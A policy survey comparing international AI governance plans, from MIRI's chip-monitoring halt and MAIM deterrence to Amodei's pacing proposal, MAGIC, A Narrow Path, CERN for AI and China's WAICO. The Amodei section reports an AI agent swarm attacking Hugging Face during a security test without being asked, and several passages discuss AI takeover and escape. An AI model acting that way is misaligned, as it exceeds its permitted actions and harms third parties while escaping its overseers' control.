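Neither government would take the other's word that it was complying, so they would monitor chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments would look for existing chips by tracing sales, watching electricity consumption, inspecting suspicious sites and listening to whistleblowers, and they would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.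 In the monitored centres, inspectors with physical access to the chips would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

The research ban is much harder to verify. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, and propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research. But developing a new idea doesn't require a factory, and may leave no trace until somebody trains a model with it. The authors admit they cannot easily predict how well any of these measures would work.

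States that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition could offer security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes to states that joined, and impose diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions on those that did not. If a state still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could also "disrupt, slow, or impede" its efforts, presumably including through sabotage. This is a shared-problem plan, because it succeeds if nobody builds superintelligence and its chip controls do not single out China. A country that had no part in writing the rules might still see it as two great powers agreeing to police everyone else.

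Whether the agreement is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. The authors argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who thinks careful developers can reduce the risk far below that will find it harder to accept decades without more capable AI. The authors acknowledge that governments might abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but see more danger in leaving superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people.

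They also concede that neither government was concerned enough in 2025 to sign the agreement, so they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with measures that increase confidence and transparency.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, also aims to stop either country from rushing to build superintelligence, but does not depend on a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

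*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power can safely let a rival build superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, and then everyone might die. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres if those failed. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states spell out how they would respond to a rival's project and build large data centres away from cities. It opposes a secret American crash programme on the model of the Manhattan Project, because China would notice it and react.

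The rest of the strategy has two parts. The first is to keep chips and the files of powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which the United States and China both have reason to want. The second is to compete with other countries by making more advanced chips in America, in case a war cuts off the supply from Taiwan, and by bringing AI and drones into the American armed forces.

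The plan is hard to classify, and "mixed" is the fairest label, because its authors want restraint on superintelligence and rivalry in most other things. They fear a loss of control that would hurt everyone, which fits the shared-problem framing, but no joint institution would enforce the restraint. MIRI would have Washington and Beijing threaten outsiders together, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to threaten each other with sabotage. That threat would also keep America from gaining an overwhelming advantage, so the plan is not lead-first either. The authors give up the American bid for dominance, which an advocate of a race would hardly do, but they would keep competing over chips and weapons.

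Deterrence of this kind works only if each side can see what the other is doing and knows roughly what the other will not tolerate. Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show whether the AI inside has begun to improve itself. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over an ordinary training run, the kind of crisis Rendall and colleagues feared.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

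The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase for his own plan. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed it.

Amodei thought that proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

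Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

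MIRI's authors had hoped to prevent the first development. They wanted a halt before AI could automate AI research, because a limit on training does not stop existing models from finding more efficient algorithms. An agreement signed now would probably also have to restrict how people use those models, which the authors had warned would require more invasive controls.

Amodei's plan is much milder than theirs. He says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he divides it into three steps:

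1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

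The steps need not come in that order. The first two can go ahead without China, which is the largest difference from the MIRI agreement.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, admit outside auditors and evaluators, and observe speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. But Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

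About a week later he took a different position. The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes his post of 6 December, in which he supported a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially one that lasted, "but we should try." Including China addresses the first of his November reasons but not the other two, so he seems to have become more willing to give up some of the benefits, or less sure that developers can build AI safely without a pause.

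He still opposed a pause by American companies alone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he considered it more realistic for the democracies to slow down while their security measures and export controls held China back, and for China to limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. President Trump rejected calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge.

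### Whether a slowdown fits with a chip ban

The September essay also repeated Anthropic's demand that the US government keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took this as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Stan observes that the ministry treated a company executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

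The Global Times, a newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, gathered three researchers to respond to Amodei. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, found the proposal groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China down by restricting its chips, computing power and models, and openly hopes to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute, objected to describing AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation. He said that once people accept that description, an AI company stops being an ordinary technology company and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

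Xiao is right about Anthropic's interests, but they do not show that the argument is wrong, and the company has accepted some delay to its own work. Xiang's objection is more serious because it concerns the plan itself. In *The Race to What?*, the American commentator Bauschard (2026) raises a related objection. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and everything else that normally decides a conflict.

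Amodei would answer Xiang that the chip ban makes the slowdown possible. *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, describes his argument from December that slowing China gives the democracies time to build safeguards without losing their lead. Besides export controls, he wanted action against distillation and better security at the laboratories, and he expected these measures to gain at least one or two years for safety work.

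Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and then runs at half speed for a year. It makes six months' worth of progress while China makes twelve, so it loses its lead. If the chip ban also cuts China to half speed, the lead remains six months, and both countries have had more time for safety work. Slowing down is therefore consistent with denying a rival chips, provided that the slowdown does not need the rival's consent. This also requires the ban to slow China about as much as the United States slows itself, which is uncertain because the importance of compute is disputed.

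The conflict appears at the plan's third step, when Beijing would have to open its data centres to inspection by a country that was trying to hold it back. It might reasonably suspect that America would use the inspections to find out what else to restrict. A ban also encourages China to build its own chip industry, and the MIRI authors warn that every loosening of supply-chain bottlenecks makes a future agreement harder to verify. The pressure that lets America slow down could therefore reduce the chances of a later joint slowdown.

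Amodei could reply that pressure gives China a reason to negotiate, or that China will restrain AI anyway to protect the Party's survival. The second reply would make the plan easier to defend because it requires no trust between the two governments. But it is a prediction about Chinese politics, and a government afraid of AI's possible effects at home could restrict public use while continuing research.

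Which framing dominates the plan depends on whether Amodei would accept if Beijing offered a verifiable pause in exchange for chips. In November he called for talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which suggests that he would refuse, at least at first. His December post comes closer to a shared-problem framing than anything he had written before, so his proposals as a whole are mixed.

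Beijing's response to that post was also milder. On 8 December Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called for a global framework "based on broad consensus" to keep AI safe and under control, and for "genuine multilateralism". She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. The tone may have changed because the commerce ministry had been responding to a demand for chip restrictions, while Mao was responding to an offer that included China.

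### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Meanwhile, the American and Chinese governments negotiated a much smaller agreement than the hypothetical ones these authors debated. They held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations during the eighth round of talks in September, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In the American side's meetings before that month's summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel through which each government could warn the other about AI incidents.

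Xi Jinping then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports, from a White House fact sheet, that the two governments would set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. According to the fact sheet, both sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, confirms the dialogue and the channel but calls the subject "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

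In a speech in New York in November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant for the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither side promised to slow down. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff the channel between them or what would happen after a warning.

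Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own. The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report does not mention a military agreement. The commitment is weak because the Chinese summary leaves it out, though it addresses a danger that both governments acknowledge.

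The United States and China continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. At the summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration was willing to exchange warnings with Beijing but had not accepted the limits on development that MIRI and, more cautiously, Amodei wanted the two countries to seek.

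## European, British and Canadian plans: joint institutions and independence

The limits that MIRI and Amodei proposed would need the consent of the governments of countries that have leading AI companies. Authors in Europe, Britain and Canada mostly write for governments of countries with few such companies. Some authors propose joint institutions to control the most dangerous AI on behalf of every country. Others worry more about their own countries' dependence on American and Chinese technology.

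### MAGIC, a world monopoly on advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They argue that waiting to inspect a finished model is too late, because its abilities can grow quickly during training. Their affiliations were in three countries: Hausenloy gave a school in Singapore, Miotti the London AI company Conjecture, and Dennis Princeton University.

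A treaty would create the consortium. The United States and China could champion it with a first group of members, but every other state would need an early and credible promise that it could join. All members would enforce the ban and share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments. Only some would have researchers in the laboratory, because wide access makes secrets harder to keep. The laboratory would not be connected to the internet, and scientists who leaked its work could go to prison. The paper suggests a site such as Singapore because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

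Members would enforce the monopoly by restricting compute. The paper suggests banning outside training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same ceiling that MIRI later chose. Cloud companies, which already record the size of their customers' training runs, would block any above the ceiling, and member states would check on each other. Later, members would keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed outside or broke the rules.

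The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs they could prove safe. They would build more capable systems only if they succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safe designs to be slower to develop and less commercially attractive, so they think competition would favour unsafe ones.

They say that they do not address whether any of this is politically feasible. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose bans at home, so the country with the most to give up would have to go first. The Oxford study *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It therefore considers an international monopoly, which is attractive because the powers would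 still have the technology, though they would have to share it.

MAGIC is still a proposal, but other authors have reworked it. Miotti and Akash Wasil combined it with a worldwide cap on compute in *Taking control* (2023). In Canada, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote the Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). It proposes that states first sign a general convention and later add protocols on particular dangers, with the riskiest work confined to a joint laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites both proposals but recommends a conditional safety treaty.

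### A Narrow Path

Miotti later founded ControlAI, a campaign group in London. Its October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. First, national laws prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions then stop rivalry between states from undermining those laws. In the last phase, scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence well enough to build powerful AI that people can control.

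Miotti explained the details in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. He called the 20 years a "forcing function" because a definite number makes planners ask whether each measure would last that long. The laws would forbid AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment, and developers of advanced systems would need a licence. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor the world's compute and check that governments enforced the rules. Members would impose sanctions on states that broke the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do riskier research than private companies could, and would give member states whatever it proved safe.

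The plan also limits the computing power of each data centre, to create a delay that Miotti compares to the "breakout time" a country needs to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10²⁷ operations and no data centre may perform more than 10¹⁹ a second. A state that broke the agreement would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to finish the run in one centre. It could finish sooner by adding chips, but other governments would have time to notice.

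Better algorithms shorten the delay. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that developers get roughly ten times as much out of the same hardware each year. At that rate, the run that took three years would take less than four months a year later. Miotti accepts that compute is an imperfect measure, so he would also test AI systems against human remote workers and treat any system that outperformed them as if it had exceeded the compute limit.

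When the podcast's host asked why a country like Nigeria would sign, Miotti cited the shared benefits and the danger that superintelligence poses to everyone. He thinks the alternative to cooperation is for one country to try to stop the others by force, which is hard to do to a nuclear power.

Neither the international agency nor GUARD has been created, and ControlAI has since concentrated on national parliaments. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it says that countries should pass their own laws first and build pressure for a treaty from there. It has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. More than 20 British parliamentarians backed its campaign in under three months, over a third of those it had briefed, and the number had passed 100 by December 2025. That is a success for a small organisation, but politicians risk much less by supporting a campaign than by voting to close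 down an industry.

### A CERN for AI

European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in the 1950s to build machines none of them could afford alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a research institute in Brussels, wants Europe to do the same for AI. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, published under the name International Center for Future Generations, proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years on compute and pursuing several lines of research into trustworthy AI at once.

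*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) followed with a blueprint for the institution. According to the Centre for Future Generations' web summary, the first members would be the EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area, along with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Member states would have ultimate control. One expert board would check that the work kept to the institution's mission, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing its systems. Legally, the institution would be a joint undertaking, a form the EU already uses to run research programmes with partners.

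A joint undertaking can govern its own laboratory but cannot forbid research elsewhere. It would add another developer of advanced AI, whereas MAGIC would leave only one. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Pataki and Reddel warn that without a large European effort the leading nations will "solidify their leads" and catching up will cost more every year. They also want more trustworthy AI, but much of their case is about Europe's economy, security and international standing. Their proposal is for a joint institution, but it has more in common with the plans for independence.

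The European Commission, the EU's executive, has adopted the name "CERN for AI" more readily than the design. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a planned network of very large data centres to a CERN for AI. The Commission also created the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* said could become the research hub of the Centre's proposal if the Commission designed it well. RAISE began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, less than half a per cent of what the Centre's first report had asked for. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary on the news site Science|Business, argues that Europe needs a single large research centre to recover its "technological sovereignty", and that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of one.

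### Independence from both superpowers

The Commission announced RAISE in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. The plan's largest item is €20 billion of public and private investment for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. At least 13 smaller "AI factories" would give European researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, make more data available, train more specialists and help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

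The Commission does talk about a race. When Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible for technology, presented the plan, she said, "The global race for AI is far from over." Two months earlier, von der Leyen had said that global leadership was still up for grabs. Judged by vocabulary alone, the plan resembles the White House's.

By the three tests, the Commission's plan is one for industrial catch-up, although it uses the language of a race. For the Commission, success means that Europe has its own computing capacity and European companies use AI widely. The danger is that Europe becomes weak and dependent, and the remedy is investment at home. The plan names no rival that Europe must keep down and proposes nothing to slow anyone else's progress. It also barely covers what happens if superintelligence arrives, so it is a transition plan only in the loose sense that the African strategies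 are.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a broader appeal at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He argued that the old international order had ruptured and that middle powers negotiate from weakness if each deals with a great power alone. He urged them to form different coalitions for different issues. He discussed AI alongside trade, defence and critical minerals, and said Canada was working on it with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

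Amodei's coalition would have the United States at its centre, whereas Carney wanted protection from American as well as Chinese pressure. Two plans can therefore both call for democracies to cooperate on AI but disagree about whether the United States should lead the coalition or is one of the powers it should protect its members from.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a think tank in Brussels that studies regulation, examines what such a policy might mean for Europe. It compares governments by how much the state controls AI and how far a few companies dominate the industry. China combines strong state control with companies that serve the state's aims. CERRE thinks the Trump administration has moved the United States in the same direction by trying to steer the whole industry in the name of beating China. In Europe, the AI Act sets a strong regulator against a few powerful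 companies, most of them foreign.

CERRE advises the EU against trying to become a third "digital empire". It recommends moderate state control and a partnership with middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Europe would use competition law and its Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms, to spread power among more companies. CERRE argues that AI is worth more to these countries as an input to the rest of the economy than as a source of geopolitical power. Amazon and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents. They would benefit from lighter state control but not from tougher competition enforcement.

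This advice conflicts with MAGIC. CERRE wants many independent developers, partly because nobody can predict which line of research will turn out best, though it acknowledges that a dispersed industry is harder for the state to monitor. Hausenloy and colleagues want a single developer because it would be easier to monitor, and they think one undetected mistake could be fatal. CERRE's plan looks better if advanced AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, but having many competing developers is a bad idea if the technology might kill everyone.

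Not all authors in these countries want independence from the United States. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), of the University of Cambridge, proposes an international agency to monitor national rules and an agreement that gives states access to advanced chips if they accept oversight. He also proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies to develop the most advanced AI within an allied bloc. Knowing his British affiliation would not have helped readers predict this combination of global rules and American leadership.

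*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, tries to reconcile national independence with international coordination. It also calls for funding developing countries' participation in global AI governance, which adds the access framing.

### The argument that racing does not pay

MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* can work only if the United States and China decide that they are better off joining. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that they would be. Their argument is based on self-interest, so it does not require either superpower to care about the rest of the world. Both work in Germany, Leonard Dung as a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, according to his staff page, as a research associate and doctoral candidate at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). They also wrote the 2026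 paper on the "triple risk" with Matthew Rendall.

They begin by granting most of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI may come soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. They then list five ways in which it could still end in catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- A person or group takes power with AI that obeys them.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
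- A series of smaller disruptions wears societies down until they collapse.
- Competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have lost control.

Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first danger. Addressing the others depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to establish however capable AI is.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower progress in AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. But if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

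The gains from racing may be smaller than they look, because dominance probably depends on the size of the lead. The paper uses a hypothetical scale of capability on which a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, though perhaps not one at level 29. The trailing country could also keep the gap small through espionage or sabotage. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the gap might widen anyway, but the chance of everyone losing control of the leading system would also rise.

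The paper turns these points into a simple game between two countries. Higher numbers are better outcomes, and only their order is meant seriously.

| View of the race | Neither races | Only one races: the racer | Only one races: the other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With greater dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With smaller gains | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With benefits from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

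The top row is a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The third row includes all the dangers and gains described in the paper, yet a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing instead of 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on the last row, which assumes that cooperation can make AI safer and reduce the risk of war.

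Even then, restraint is the better choice only for a country that trusts its rival enough. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Taking the numbers literally, restraint is better when *p* is above one third. The two authors reply that *p* is not fixed, because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, and inspections and sanctions can make cheating less attractive. They also leave open the possibility that a race could be worse for a country than losing to its rival, in which case restraint would be better whatever the rival did.

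Their assumption that racing makes AI more dangerous does not hold in every model. UChicago Harris (2026) reports on an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which competition can make the race to AGI less risky. However, the model covers companies rather than states, so it does not account for the risk of preventive war.

### What middle powers can bargain with

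Even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, states without leading developers seem unable to make the United States or China join if their governments disagree. If Europe, Britain and Canada adopted MAGIC's ban by themselves, they would restrict companies such as France's Mistral while the leading American and Chinese companies continued at home. A country with little compute also gives up little by accepting a limit on it, so its offer may not impress anyone.

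Supporters of middle-power cooperation reply that these countries have other things the superpowers need. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the supply chain also runs through South Korea and Japan. Carney argued that countries can use such advantages better together than separately. CERRE likewise thinks that Washington's turn towards state direction has put the EU in a "pivotal position".

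These advantages suit some demands better than others. A company that wants European customers may agree to test its models and report accidents. It is much less likely to give up superintelligence to keep those customers, since it could train the model in Texas and sell it elsewhere. Withholding ASML's machines would do more damage, but slowly, because chipmakers could go on using the ones they have. The machines also contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate. And Europeans depend on American AI, as they were reminded when Anthropic suspended two Claude models in June 2026.

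*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* calls for more forceful action by middle powers. It revives the idea of MAGIC, an organisation that would hold most of the world's most advanced compute in a few secure sites. MAGIC would start with decision rules like those of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the EU. France, Britain and the EU, or any other willing states, would form an open coalition and announce roughly what kinds of AI development they would act to stop. In extreme cases, a state could intervene on its own.

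France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so other governments would have to take them seriously. But a threat by either to sabotage an American data centre would be hard to believe, and making it could damage the alliance without slowing AI down. The post also predicts that chip access will give less leverage over China as China builds its own industry, which would give middle powers a reason to bargain soon.

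Third countries may be more useful as inspectors. In the last row of the game, each superpower holds back only if it expects the other to, and neither will readily let the other's officials into its data centres. Both might find inspectors from a third country easier to accept. Beijing would probably not regard Canada or the Netherlands as neutral, since both are American allies in NATO, but Singapore or Switzerland would have a better chance of being accepted.

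## Chinese proposals: cooperation abroad and technological advantage at home

China's government also wants joint institutions for AI, but mainly to spread the technology, whereas MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* would restrict it. The government has explained this position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and the July 2026 agreement that founded WAICO. The leadership also tells Chinese readers that it wants China to lead the world in AI.

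### What Beijing proposes to other governments

Xi Jinping launched the Initiative in Beijing at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It is a short list of principles with no budget or timetable. One principle is that AI should always stay under human control, which anyone worried about superintelligence could support. Most of the others concern how states should treat each other.

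The Initiative's main principle is equal sovereignty. Every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Including "social system" rules out excluding a state for being a one-party dictatorship, which is how Amodei's coalition would exclude China. The Initiative also calls for suppliers of AI services to obey the laws of the countries they sell to and keep out of their politics. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that stop other countries from developing AI. It does not mention the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious example.

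China wants the United Nations to be the main place where governments make rules for AI. This suits China because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and China has a veto in the Security Council. It also suits many smaller states that have no seat anywhere else. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governance in August 2025, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

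The third principle is capacity building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power they need to use AI. This takes up much of the Action Plan, whose thirteen points cover subjects such as data centres, electricity, open-source software and the use of AI in public services. On safety, the plan recommends risk assessments, shared information about threats and common technical standards. It does not propose capping training or licensing developers.

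Success in these texts means that every country benefits from AI and has a say in its rules. The danger they mention most often is that a few countries or companies will keep AI to themselves, and they propose training, infrastructure and representation as the remedy. This is an access framing, although the principle of human control adds an element of the shared-problem framing.

### What WAICO can and cannot do

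Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The White House had published its plan for "Winning the Race" three days earlier. A year after Li's proposal, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai.

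*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among WAICO's founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. With China, that makes 29 founders, none of them an EU member or the United States. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* also names South Africa and Indonesia. China is the only founder with leading AI developers, so WAICO could not have restrained the American companies even if its members had wanted it to.

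Membership grew quickly at first. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed in Beijing on 31 July, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds that Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day and Dominica the day before. The total reached 38 by the middle of August. A foreign ministry spokesman gave the same figure for founding members on 9 November, though states that join later may not count as founders.

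In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) describe three areas of work for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The first is building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encouraging open-source projects and promoting China's "AI+" policy of putting AI to use throughout the economy. The third is supporting the UN's role and its development goals. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards, which would help AI products from different countries work together.

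These official accounts include no mention of WAICO having inspectors, the power to impose limits or a way to punish members. Sun and Zhou report that it is a platform for exchange and cooperation, that members remain free to work with outsiders, and that joining will bring no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, consists almost entirely of constraints. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run could use WAICO only to discuss it.

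The principle of equal sovereignty makes this hard to change. A halt on superintelligence requires outsiders to inspect a country's data centres and tell it what it may not build. States can consent to this, as they do with nuclear inspections, so sovereignty does not forbid it. But an organisation that attracts members by promising not to constrain them would then have to persuade those members to accept constraints.

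WAICO was not yet fully working by late 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported the foreign ministry as saying that China was the first country to ratify and that the next task was to get the organisation running.

### What the leadership tells Chinese readers

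In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan for ministries, provinces and companies. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and calls on China to build a first-mover advantage. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and reach a world-leading level in theory, technology and applications by 2030.

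By then China should also be the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation, in the usual English translation. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could also mean "a major centre". In either reading, China clearly aims to reach a world-leading level.

Each stage had a target for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan for 2020, 400 billion for 2025 and one trillion for 2030. The industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026). By that figure, China reached the 2030 target five years early, if officials still count the same companies as "core". Sales figures cannot show whether China has reached the scientific goal.

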